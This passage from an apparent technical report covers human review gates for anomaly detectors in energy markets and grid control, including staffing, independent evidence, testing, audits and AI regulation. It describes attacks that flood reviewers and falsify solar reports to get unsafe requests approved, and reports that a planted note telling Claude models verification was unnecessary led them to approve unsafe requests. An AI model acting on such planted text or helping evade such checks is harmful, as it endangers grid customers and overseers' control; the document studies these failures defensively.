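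If the reviewer always takes the order with the shortest deadline, a stream of small urgent orders could keep them from ever reaching a large one. When the queue is too long to finish, the program should set aside orders that nobody can review in time and rank the rest by the loss that each minute of review would prevent. The default action then applies to any order not reviewed in time.

Suppression, which hides an alert that would normally appear, is riskier than ranking because the reviewer doesn't know what is missing. It makes sense when the company knows the explanation in advance. If a power station is closed for repairs until 18:00 on 30 June, nobody needs a daily alert that its output is zero. The company should record the reason for the suppression, who approved it, the exact alert it covers and when it ends. If the station suddenly offers 400 MW during the repairs, the program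 should still show an alert, because that is a different anomaly. The company must also decide what happens to the held order, because if the program hides the alert but keeps the hold, the order waits for a reviewer who doesn't know it exists.

A milder version delays the notification. The liquid-argon system described in *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) notifies staff of critical alarms at any hour but holds non-critical nighttime alarms until business hours.

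### Adding people for the peaks

Once a company has cut its alerts, it can plan staff around the busy hours. If 50 alerts still arrive in the hour before noon, the Erlang C formula gives estimates of 31% waiting more than five minutes with three reviewers and about 3% with four. These figures are rough because the formula describes a queue that has settled down, and an hour may be too short for that. The company wouldn't need four reviewers all day, since three people with other jobs could join the regular reviewer for that hour, provided they practise often enough to be quick.

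Forecasts of alert peaks would help because, unlike the noon peak, those caused by a storm or a failed feed aren't predictable. A project for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, developed programs that forecast the number of alarms in the near future, using 5.8 million synthetic alarms and then real ones from AEMO. The researchers called the early results promising.

Companies are often tempted to staff for quiet days. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) sets out a way to check control-room staffing, which HSE commissioned after it noticed that chemical sites were cutting their operating teams. A review gate is vulnerable to the same cuts because it will look overstaffed on most days.

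### Programs that sort alarms

Machine learning could do some of the grouping and ranking of alerts. Goodwin and colleagues report that staff at an AEMO workshop wanted to try AI for filtering alarms while keeping human oversight. EPRI (2026), the American power research institute, offers a language-model tool called aLLarMa that answers questions about alarms and is meant to shorten response times. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm dashboard whose AI model runs on the control room's own computers. So far, there is little measured evidence that such tools achieve their aims.

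Kelly's *Control Room of the Future* (2024) is the test closest to a working control room. It used 8.8 million of AEMO's own alarm records from two months, or about 100 a minute. Most were messages about communications and computer systems rather than alarms in the ordinary sense. Operators labelled some of the records by hand, and a small neural network learned to classify whether an alarm belonged to a real incident, with about 93% accuracy.

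That figure comes from only 82 test records, of which 66 had nothing to do with an incident. A program that classified every record as "no incident" would have scored 80%. The network made about six mistakes, and if they were all missed incident alarms, it missed more than a third of the 16 in the test. Kelly acknowledges that the sample is small. The labelling also showed that some major incidents caused no surge in alarms, so a program that looks only for surges would miss them.

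*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes language models that read combined security alerts and closed the ones they judged harmless. In one comparison, a commercial model wrongly closed 45.2% of the alerts about real attacks. A small model trained on labelled examples wrongly closed 26.9%, and further training with rewards for correct answers lowered this to 15.6%. But the small model had seen all of these attack types in training. The reward training also made it more likely to close alerts in general, which hurt its results most on unfamiliar attacks.

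The researchers then added a fixed rule that let the commercial model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and its risk score was below 0.9. The rule kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that the model would otherwise have closed. It recovered six of the 17 attacks that had disappeared completely and added 4.6 false alarms a day. The improvement was worth the extra false alarms, but 11 attacks were still lost. An energy company would do better to let such a program group and rank alerts without closing any. If it has to close some, a person should check a random sample of them every day.

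Detectors may also perform worse outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Fixing the rate is practical because a company can choose the threshold based on the number of alerts its staff can handle. On a simulated chemical process, the classical methods caught every moderate-severity case of six of the seven kinds of disturbance. On data from a real sodium facility, detection rates fell by varying amounts, and the neural networks did worst. The two processes were different, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from moving to real data. Even so, the results show that a company should measure a detector on its own records before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

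Even a perfect sorting program would not correct a badly set alarm threshold. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) points out that the telecoms research it reviews on grouping and ranking alarms takes the threshold as given. If the threshold is far too low, the company should raise it.

### When someone floods the gate on purpose

An attacker who keeps reviewers busy with harmless alerts can get a harmful order released by default or approved in a hurry. If the gate cancels orders by default, these alerts instead block other companies' sound orders, which may be what the attacker wants.

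The company running the review can limit how much review time any one account, or group of linked accounts, can use. Once an account reaches its limit, its further suspicious orders wait as a group, and someone phones the company that owns the account. A legitimate company with a broken program would probably be glad of the call. The company running the review should also reserve at least one reviewer for the orders with the largest possible losses, so that a thousand small alerts can't delay a 500 MW order.

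A sudden rise in alerts should trigger a warning to a supervisor, who can bring in more people or pause the source. Hard limits on volume must stay in force throughout, and staff shouldn't loosen the threshold or switch the default to release just to clear the queue, since an attacker may be waiting for that. If the company needs emergency settings, it should choose them beforehand and require a second person to approve the change.

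## Giving the reviewer independent evidence

A reviewer with plenty of time can still release a harmful order if the data on the screen contain the same error as the order. Suppose a wind farm can produce 40 MW, but a fault in its data feed multiplies every figure by ten. The trading program reads a forecast of 400 MW and offers that amount. The detector flags the order because it is ten times the previous day's. The reviewer sees the 400 MW forecast next to the explanation "unusually high wind forecast" and releases the order. The forecast and the order agree only because both come from the faulty feed.

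The farm's registered capacity or a phone call to its control room would have exposed the error. Both are independent evidence, meaning data or calculations that do not share the detector's sources of error. An average alert on the invented platform's strict setting has a 0.79% chance of concerning a harmful order. Suppose an independent source contradicts 90% of harmful orders and 5% of sound ones. A contradiction then raises the chance to 12.5%, while agreement lowers it to 0.08%, which is too low to justify a review. A second figure from the faulty feed would agree with the order whether it was harmful or sound, so the chance would stay at 0.79%.

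Some recent designs for AI in grid control rooms leave the final decision to a person. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, require an operator to approve any action that changes the system. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tests each action that a language model proposes on a computer model of the grid. The software blocks any action that would break a limit and can pass it to an operator with a list of those limits. Rafy's safety guarantee does not cover incorrect measurements or out-of-date records of how the grid is connected, and an operator who sees only the list cannot notice either problem.

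### A grid that the gate cannot see

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested what happens when the measurements or records are wrong. The simulated feeder, a local network that carries power from a substation to customers, has 123 connection points, called buses, and 26 solar installations. Solar output raises the voltage nearby, so the operator sometimes limits it. Each test involves a request to increase the output of two to five installations that the operator has limited to at most a fifth of their available output. Granting the request is safe if the voltage at every bus then stays between 95% and 105% of its nominal value.

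Xia kept two versions of the grid. A hidden version determined the true voltages, while the gate had access only to the operator's version, a computer model built from records and updated with measurements. A separate program scored each decision against the hidden grid. Xia deliberately made the 1,654 requests difficult. Safe requests brought the highest voltage to between 104% and 104.95%, and unsafe ones brought it to between 105.05% and 106.5%.

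The ordinary gate uses physics and statistics rather than a learned detector. It predicts the voltages after the change and runs standard tests for bad measurements. With correct data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Xia then simulated an attacker who controls what the solar installations report through a cloud service. The feeder has few other instruments, so the operator's estimate depends heavily on those reports. In a typical case, the attacker changed no reported voltage by more than about 0.5%, and the results of the bad-measurement tests barely changed. Under attack, the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests.

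The table compares this gate with Xia's alternatives. All but the first also run the bad-data tests. The third column covers an honest mistake in which the records assign a solar installation to the wrong phase (one of the feeder's three separate current-carrying conductors).

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Unsafe requests approved with a wrong phase record | Safe requests rejected with correct data |
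|---|---|---|---|
| Grid model alone | 100% | 43% | 2% |
| Grid model with bad-data tests | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Added safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Added safety margin of 1% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Recalculation from new solar reports | 82% | 29% | 18% |
| Comparison of smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Recalculation from smart meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Recalculation from smart meters and a trial release | 3% | 12% | 22% |

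The best evidence that using an independent source helps comes from comparing the two recalculations without a trial release. Both use the same formula, but one relies on new solar reports, which the attacker can falsify, and the other on smart meters, which the attacker can't alter and which send their readings through a separate network. Switching from the solar reports to the smart meters cut unsafe approvals from 82% to 3%.

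Adding the requested change to a meter reading can catch an attack that comparing the reading with the estimate might miss. Suppose the true voltage at a bus is 104.2%, the attacker has lowered the estimate to 103.6%, and the requested change would add 1.2 points. Using the estimate, the gate predicts 104.8% and approves. A smart meter at the bus reads 104.3%, which differs from the estimate by only about twice the meter's usual error, so comparing the two may not reveal the attack. But if the gate adds 1.2 points to the meter reading, it gets 105.5%, which is over the limit, and rejects the request. In a trial release, the gate first allows a quarter or half of the change and checks whether the voltage rises as predicted.

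Xia also fed the four meter readings into the operator's estimate instead of using them as a separate check. With both methods set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the combined estimate let through 32% of unsafe requests, while the separate check let through 8%. The false solar reports outweighed the meters in the combined estimate. Giving all solar reports much less weight closed most of the gap, but the operator would have to know in advance which source to distrust.

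The 3% rate applies to attacks designed against the ordinary gate. When Xia let the attacker target the new gate, that gate approved 87% of unsafe requests. The attacker had reported that the solar installations were already producing nearly as much as they could, so the grid model predicted only a small rise in voltage. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the limits the operator had set, which the attacker couldn't change. After the fix, targeted attacks still got 20% of unsafe requests approved.

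Wrong phase records were harder to deal with because the operator uses the same records to interpret the smart meters, so the meters were independent only of the solar reports. A company should therefore trace the two figures it compares back to their instruments, records and software, and ask whether a single fault could change both.

The new gate's main drawback is that it rejects some safe requests. Without the trial release, it rejected 56% of safe requests that came within 0.25 percentage points of the limit, but only 1% of those that stayed at least 0.75 points below it. A company could reserve the extra check for requests close to the limit. Using one meter instead of four reduced rejections of safe requests to 11%, but raised unsafe approvals under attack to 19%.

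Xia also had three of Anthropic's Claude models decide on requests, with the option of checking smart-meter readings. Without any gate, they checked the meters in 89% to 100% of cases, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack took the voltage over the limit. But a note in the data stating that verification was unnecessary led two of the models to approve three unsafe requests in full. In a further test, two models nearly always used the gate when it was offered as an optional tool, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. People may behave differently, but the effect of the note is a good reason to have the gate fetch the independent reading itself.

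### When the program is wrong and the measurements are right

Bahi and Masrur studied a different problem in their simulated rural grid. The measurements were correct apart from ordinary noise and gaps, but the three programs running the grid made mistakes, which the researchers call hallucinations. An action counts as hallucinated in any of these cases:

- It breaks an equipment limit.
- It takes a voltage clearly outside the permitted range when a controller that knows the true state could have avoided this.
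- It comes with a stated voltage or curtailment that the action would not produce.
- The software can't read it.

The researchers ran the grid for 16 test days, with about 126 injected error episodes per run. They counted the voltage at each bus in each quarter-hour, which gave roughly 150,000 values.

| Protection | Voltages outside the limits | Hallucinated actions carried out per run | Renewable energy curtailed |
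|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 37.7 | 30.1 MWh |
| Standard bad-data test | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| Simulation of each action | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| GridAnchor, the learned detector | 0 | 0 | 32.7 MWh |
| Adjustment of every action, without a detector | 0 | 0 | 50.0 MWh |
| Controller that knows the true state | 0 | 0 | 30.0 MWh |

GridAnchor prevented every voltage violation and curtailed 8.9% more renewable energy than the all-knowing controller. But the bad-data test and the simulation left fewer than one value per run outside the limits on average, and their differences from GridAnchor were not statistically significant. Sixteen days are too few to show that the methods are equally good. The simpler detectors also used GridAnchor's method of repairing flagged actions, so much of the protection may come from the repair.

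The simulation that did so well here resembles the ordinary gate that approved 95% of unsafe requests in Xia's test. A simple check can catch most of a program's mistakes, but only if the measurements are right. A company that can afford only one improvement should probably buy a second source of measurements rather than a more sophisticated detector.

### What a simulated operator cannot show

Xia's gate sends rejected requests to a human operator with the failed check attached, but the study does not examine what the operator does next. Neither this study nor Bahi and Masrur's included a real or simulated operator.

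Researchers could add a simulated operator who releases 90% of the safe requests that Xia's gate rejects and 10% of the unsafe ones. Needless rejections would fall from 22% to 2.2%, while unsafe approvals under attack would rise from 3.1% to 12.8%. But these results follow from the 90% and 10% that the researchers chose, so they can't show how often a real operator would be right.

A real operator may be on the phone about a storm when the alert arrives, or may know that a crew is working at the substation. Past alerts also affect how people treat the next one. If one near-limit request in 100 were unsafe, Xia's gate would reject about 22 safe requests for every unsafe one it rejected, a precision of roughly 4%. Operators might start releasing rejected requests without reading the meter values, and only a trial with working operators could show whether they do.

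### A screen for one decision

The reviewer needs enough information on one screen to make the decision. The table shows what that screen might contain for the solar request in the earlier example.

| Part of the screen | Example at 12:09 |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Raise the limit on three solar installations near bus 76 from 0.4 MW to 1.6 MW in total |
| Reason for the alert | Predicted voltage at bus 76: 105.5%; limit: 105% |
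| Independent measurement | Smart meter at 12:04: 104.3%; estimate from solar reports: 103.6% |
| If held | Up to 1.2 MW of solar output lost, worth about €60 an hour |
| If released | Voltage probably too high for nearby customers until the operator restores the limit |
| Time left | 11 minutes |
| Default action | The limit stays at 0.4 MW |

The screen should show the meter reading and the estimate separately, because averaging them would hide the disagreement the reviewer needs to investigate. It should also show the source and time of each figure. Reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes, so the gate should request the reading as soon as it raises the alert. If no independent measurement is available, the screen should show that, or the reviewer may think two figures from the same feed confirm each other.

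The alert should identify the suspected source without implying that a particular number must be wrong. In Bahi and Masrur's test, on average 85% of the values flagged in a time step with an alert were sound. But when GridAnchor flagged something during an injected episode, it correctly named the program where the error began in about 95% of cases. The gate should also calculate the consequences itself, because even without injected errors, the language model in that test sometimes gave a total curtailment that its own action would not produce.

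The reviewer may also need the option to release only part of an item. Allowing half of the solar increase would raise the voltage by about 0.6 points to 104.9%, just under the limit. The operator could then read the meter again before allowing the rest.

For a trading order, the independent evidence might be the unit's registered capacity or the trader's answer by phone. The reviewer should take the phone number from the company's directory, because an attacker who sent the order could also have supplied a false number. For a settlement payment, the evidence might be a reading from a second meter at the same site.

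### Asking for the person's judgement first

If the screen opens with the detector's verdict, the reviewer may look for reasons to agree with it. The screen could instead show the order and the independent evidence first, then reveal the verdict after the reviewer has given a judgment.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) compared the two sequences in a randomised experiment with student teachers. The participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, and half of the AI advice was deliberately wrong. The main analysis covered 218 participants, including a group without AI.

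| | Own judgement first | AI advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the advice was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Wrong advice copied in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct answers when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first raised accuracy by 16.2 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by one point when the advice was right. Taken at face value, these figures imply that judging first improves overall accuracy whenever more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. The one-point loss was not statistically significant, but the true loss could be larger. Most alerts on the invented platform are false alarms, so its reviewers would receive wrong advice well over 6% of the time. However, student teachers choosing between written options are in a very different situation from operators with a market about to close.

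Three face-matching experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) were less encouraging, with no significant overall gain from delaying AI advice or similarity scores. In one experiment, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. In 25.6% of the cases that the AI got wrong, they had made the same mistake, so they got no warning. An energy company would have the same problem if it alerted reviewers only when they disagreed with the AI.

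Asking for a judgement first also interrupts the reviewer. *Who Goes First?* (2022), which tested both sequences with 19 veterinary radiologists, suggests that AI output may help most when it disrupts people's thinking least. For an order with 20 minutes left, the reviewer could answer "What volume would you expect?" before seeing the score. With two minutes left, the screen should show everything at once.

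If reviewers see only flagged orders, they know each one was judged suspicious, even when the alert itself is hidden. The occasional reviews of randomly chosen orders would help if those orders look the same on screen as flagged ones, because reviewers would then have to judge the order itself.

### When a second person helps

Two people can approve the same mistake if both rely on the same data. Suppose one reviewer releases 10% of the harmful orders that the detector flags. Of all the harmful orders flagged, 4% are released because false data would mislead anyone who looked at the feed, and 6% because of individual slips, which a second reviewer would make independently. If both people must approve a release, the share of harmful orders released falls from 10% to about 4.4%. A third approver would lower it only to 4.0%, and reducing it further requires independent evidence.

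Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) is a study of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in hospital. Most nurses complied with the requirement, but they rarely checked independently. When the two checks weren't independent, the results differed little from those of a single check. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that in observational studies, nurses carried out the required double-check for roughly 50% to almost 100% of doses. They also cite a 2020 review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm more than a single check does.

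*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* found fewer and less serious errors when nurses double-checked without being required to. The study was observational, so the nurses who chose to check may simply have been more careful or had more time.

A second person can also check the step that contains an error and still miss it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses had checked the step that was wrong. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports that second checks in children's wards had become "performative at best", partly because staff lacked time. One nurse said of a familiar dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right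 today". A reviewer who sees the same wind farm's order every morning could easily reason the same way.

A second reviewer of an energy order should decide before seeing the first reviewer's decision. Ideally, they would also use different evidence, with one phoning the trader and the other checking the unit's capacity in the register. Neither should be the person who entered the order. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague, and that each checker may rely on the other to be careful. Separate decisions reduce both problems, provided a junior reviewer can stop an order without the senior's permission.

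Requiring two approvals for every alert would be too expensive for the hypothetical platform. Under the strict setting, a second reviewer would check about 95 orders a day that the first had cleared. At the earlier cost and error rates, this would cost about €143,000 a day in reviews and wrongly stopped orders and prevent about €45,000 in losses. The second check would save money only if a harmful order cost more than about €3.2 million. The platform should reserve it for orders that could cost that much and include the second reviewer's time in the deadline. If the two reviewers disagree, the order should stay on hold while they look for another source of evidence, and the default action should apply if time runs out.

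## Testing the gate and meeting legal duties

The invented platform's figures, such as a detector that catches 80% of harmful orders and a reviewer who stops 90% of those, are assumptions. A real company has to measure its own rates before it lets a detector hold any orders, and keep measuring them because detectors, traders and markets change. The law in Europe will soon require some of this work, mainly for detectors that protect people and equipment.

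### Five tests before launch

In their joint guidance from December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies advise companies to test an AI system first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic equipment outside live operations, and only then in production. For a review gate, this progression can be split into five tests. The numerical limits in the table come from the cost model and the platform's strict setting. They mark the point where the gate costs more than it saves, so a sensible company would demand better results than these limits require.

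| Test | What it measures | Result that should stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past orders | How many known harmful orders the detector catches, and how many sound ones it flags | The detector may be catching less than 17% of harmful orders |
| Silent run beside live trading | Number, timing and delay of alerts on live data | The busiest hour brings more alerts than the reviewers on duty can handle |
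| Inserted test cases | Whether the detector, hold, alert and default action work together | A test order gets past a hold, or the wrong default action runs |
| Rehearsal under load | Reviewers' accuracy and speed | Reviewers wrongly stop a third of sound orders, or one review in 20 overruns the time limit |
| Launch on a limited class | Effects on real trading | Wrong holds cost more than a limit set beforehand |

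In a replay, engineers run the detector on a year of past orders in their original sequence. The detector may use only data that existed when each order arrived, and engineers must train it only on orders from before that year. Otherwise it would already have some of the answers.

The 17% limit is a break-even point. At the strict setting, reviewing about 100 false alarms and wrongly stopping five sound orders costs €150,000 a day. Flagging a harmful order saves €900,000 on average, because the reviewer stops 90% of the harmful orders flagged. With one harmful order a day, the detector has to flag about one in six to cover the daily cost.

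A year on the platform contains 365 harmful orders. If the detector catches 292 of them, its true catch rate is probably between 76% and 84%. If an exchange has only two known errors and the detector catches both, its true catch rate could still be as low as 22% (at 95% confidence). A replay also includes only the harmful orders that somebody noticed at the time, so if the detector flags one that everybody missed, it counts as a false alarm.

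During the silent run, the detector scores live orders but can't hold them, and reviewers don't see its alerts. The run shows whether live feeds arrive late or in a different format from the archive. Four weeks are enough to count alerts on ordinary days, but they may not include a storm, a public holiday or the change to summer time, when the day has 23 hours. If the run produces 50 alerts before noon, as in the earlier example, the company should delay the launch until it reduces the number of alerts or adds reviewers. The company also has to decide in advance what happens if the silent detector flags an obviously dangerous order. Somebody outside the test should be able to see the highest scores and phone the trader.

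For the third test, staff alter copies of sound orders, for example by adding a zero, swapping buying for selling, or raising the volume by 3% a day. Someone who didn't build the detector should write some of the cases, since builders tend to test for the errors they had in mind. Staff should also disconnect a data feed, switch the detector off, and let a time limit expire with nobody logged in. Every test order needs a tag that keeps it from reaching the exchange, and the company should confirm that the tag works before testing. If the gate correctly holds 299 varied test orders in a row, the company can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1% of similar orders.

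In the rehearsal, reviewers work a realistic shift, with alerts arriving at the peak rate, phones ringing and a feed that fails halfway through. The strict setting saves about €670,000 a day before counting the cost of wrongly stopped orders. Stopping all 100 sound orders would cost €2 million, so stopping about a third of them would cancel the saving.

Rehearsals tend to overstate how well reviewers perform. If 30 of the 100 orders in an exercise are harmful, reviewers soon come to expect harmful orders, but on the platform fewer than one in 100 alerts concerns one. Thirty harmful orders also give only a rough estimate, since a team that stops 27 of them could have a true hit rate anywhere from 73% to 98%. Mixing a few test orders into the ordinary queue over several months gives a more realistic figure.

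The company should first use the gate on a class of live orders where a wrong hold does little damage, such as day-ahead orders that arrive before 10:00, two hours before the auction closes. It could apply the gate to half of the accounts, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest to learn whether traders respond to holds by entering orders twice or by waiting until after 10:00. The company would learn little about missed harmful orders from a limited launch, however. If the class contains 1,000 orders a day, a harmful one will arrive only about once every 100 days.

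The gate should go through the replay again whenever the detector is retrained, its threshold changes or the market introduces a new product. When the Nordic day-ahead auction introduced quarter-hour products in October 2025, any detector trained only on hourly orders needed testing again.

### Why precision cannot reveal misses

After launch, precision is the easiest figure to collect because reviewers look at every alert anyway, but it describes only the orders that the detector flagged. Suppose two platforms each get 101 alerts a day, of which an average of 0.8 concern harmful orders. The first platform's detector misses another 0.2 harmful orders a day, and the second's misses another 7.2. Both detectors have a precision of 0.79%, but the first catches 80% of harmful orders and the second catches 10%. Reviewers can't see this difference from the alerts alone.

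To find misses, an auditor has to check orders that raised no alert. If a share r of them is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains no harmful order is

(1 − r)^n

This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. The table applies the rule to the platform's strict setting, at three minutes per order.

| Orders the auditor samples | Share that is harmful | Sample with a 95% chance of including a harmful order | Working time |
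|---|---|---|---|
| All orders without an alert | 1 in 500,000 | 1,500,000 | 75,000 hours |
| The 900 a day that scored just below the threshold | 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 | 900 hours |
| Flagged orders that the reviewer released | 1 in 1,200 | 3,600 | 180 hours |

In the first row, finding a single miss would take one person about 40 years of work. Estimating the miss rate to within 20% would take about 100 misses, or 50 million orders, which is more than the platform handles in a year. Even if an auditor checks 1,000 random unflagged orders and finds nothing wrong, up to 0.3% of such orders could still be harmful, which would be 300 a day.

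The auditor finds many more of the detector's misses by concentrating on orders just below the threshold, which contain three quarters of them in this example. The auditor still needs a small random sample of the rest, because an attacker would try to score low. The auditor should report the two groups separately. If the random sample covers 100 of the remaining 99,000 orders a day, each harmful order in it represents 990, so finding just one would dominate a combined estimate.

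Complaints, corrected meter data and requests to recall trades can also reveal harmful orders that the detector missed. Suppose that over several months, reviewers confirm 80 harmful orders among the alerts, and complaints reveal 50, of which the detector had flagged 40. This suggests that the detector caught 80% of harmful orders and that there were about 100 in total. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The method assumes that the two sources find errors independently, but huge errors tend both to trigger alerts and to provoke complaints, so the true catch rate is probably lower than 80%.

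### Re-reviewing decisions and keeping a log

Harmful orders that a reviewer releases are easier to find than those the detector misses. On the strict setting, the reviewer releases about 95 orders a day, so an auditor who checked every release for 38 days would probably find at least one harmful order. The auditor should not see the reviewer's decision, and should use evidence that arrived after it, such as the trader's confirmation or the meter reading.

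An auditor should also check the orders that the reviewer stops. On average, the reviewer stops 0.72 harmful orders and five sound ones a day, so about seven out of eight stops are mistakes. Because there are fewer than six stops a day, the auditor can check them all.

The log should record when each step of the review began and ended, who decided, what evidence they had on screen, and which version of the detector raised the alert. Overrides and default actions need separate entries. A reviewer who releases 95% of alerts may be doing an excellent job, because almost all of them are false alarms, or may be clicking without reading. The recorded times help distinguish these cases, since nobody can check a wind farm's capacity in four seconds. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs, outputs and times, and giving it an identity distinct from those of users and other machines. Without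 a distinct identity, an auditor can't tell whether a person or a program released an order.

A company should examine these records at least once a year, as Australia's grid operator does for its review of flagged prices.

### What binds an energy company

Much of the official material on AI in energy is advice. The table shows the position as of December 2026, including guidance from Ofgem, the British energy regulator.

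| Document | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human-oversight article | From 2 December 2027 for the energy category | Learned safety components in electricity, gas, heating and water supply |
| NERC's approved reliability standards | Yes, in the United States | Reliability and security of the high-voltage grid, with no specific rules on AI |
| New York's order of September 2026 | Yes, for the state's utilities | Reporting of AI uses and policies |
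| Joint guidance of December 2025 | No | AI in operational technology |
| NERC's 2026 security roadmap | No | Possible changes to its standards |
| Ofgem's guidance of May 2025 | No | Ethical use of AI in the British energy sector |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | No | AI risks in any industry |

EU law separately requires companies that trade energy by algorithm to have risk controls and order limits, whether or not the algorithm uses machine learning.

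### The joint guidance of December 2025

The joint guidance is the most detailed official advice on AI in plant and grid control. It mainly covers machine learning and language models, though the agencies say companies may also apply it to statistical and rule-based systems. The agencies' firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plant and grid control, because the models can make up plausible but false information. A company that follows this advice could let a language model summarise an alert about a breaker command, but not decide whether to release the command.

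Where AI changes how equipment is controlled, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and changes of operating state as points where a person can step in. It also says staff should be able to check the AI's output against independent evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or their own senses. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A company could guard against this by having reviewers do some rehearsals with the detector off.

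Under the guidance, companies should set performance thresholds that trigger the failsafe described earlier and document how staff bypass or replace the AI. On the invented platform, the company might switch off the learned detector if it missed half of the last 20 harmful orders inserted as tests, while keeping fixed volume limits in force. The guidance also recommends asking vendors for a way to disable AI features, which some equipment now includes as standard.

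The guidance also uses anomaly detection to monitor the AI itself. In its example, a machine-learning model predicts when equipment will need maintenance, and a simple statistical test flags predictions that fall far outside the usual range. The same idea works for a review gate. If the detector normally raises about 100 alerts a day, a day with none probably means it has stopped working and should trigger a warning.

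According to the guidance, companies should also know how a system's false alarms compare with the base rate of true ones. The guidance sets no limit for either and gives no review time or minimum sample, so it is more useful for deciding what to consider than for setting thresholds. Firms that sell anomaly detection, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to it.

### The EU AI Act's energy category

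The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest rules on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act as adopted defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. According to its preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count.

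The category therefore depends on what the detector protects. A classification of some typical detectors might look like this:

- A learned detector that holds a breaker command because a crew may be working on the line is probably high-risk, since a miss could kill someone.
- A learned detector that flags mistyped orders is probably not, since a miss costs money without endangering people or equipment.
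- A tool that looks for payment fraud or manipulated prices falls outside the energy category for the same reason. The Act's separate category for credit scoring also exempts the detection of financial fraud.
- A fixed rule such as Nord Pool's yellow flag is outside the Act altogether, because the preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.

If one program checks a battery's commands for both fire risk and trading mistakes, the fire-risk function could make the whole program high-risk. The company could avoid this by separating the two functions. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft European Commission guidance under which an AI system in a regulated product can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, as well as its stated purpose. Under the same draft, suppliers of general-purpose AI who want to avoid the stricter duties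 are expected to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documents and contracts. A company that builds a gate around a language model should read those terms before connecting the gate to a breaker.

Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. The developer must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

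- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow its output without enough checking
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system so that it comes to rest in a safe state

The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A grid company that builds a detector for its own use has the duties of both builder and user.

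The fourth ability is hard to provide at a review gate. A reviewer can easily override a hold, but has nothing to override when the detector misses an anomaly. Auditing unflagged items is the only way to oversee what the detector doesn't flag. The last ability, switching off the detector, leaves held commands in the queue. The company must decide what happens to them, and releasing them all is rarely safe.

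Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate or review time, and it requires verification by two people only for certain biometric identification systems. A company could formally comply even if its reviewer missed most harmful commands. The rehearsal and the audit would show whether the reviewer was missing them.

None of these duties applies to energy companies yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They moved the start date for the energy category's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as certain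 machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk duties also exempt systems already on the market before the start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, with a stricter rule for systems intended for public authorities. A company might try to avoid the duties by installing a detector in November 2027 and then leaving it alone, but this could be expensive because a detector that nobody retrains gets worse as the market changes.

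### NERC, Ofgem, NIST and New York

In the United States, once the federal energy commission approves a NERC reliability standard, either NERC or the commission can legally enforce it (Federal Register, 2026). NERC's CIP security standards cover the computers that monitor and control the high-voltage grid. Almost all of these standards predate generative AI and don't address it, according to a post on Energy Central. A detector on one of these computers still has to meet the standards' ordinary requirements. For example, CIP-010 requires owners of the most critical systems to test software changes for harm to security before they go live. That test would not show how many harmful commands the detector misses.

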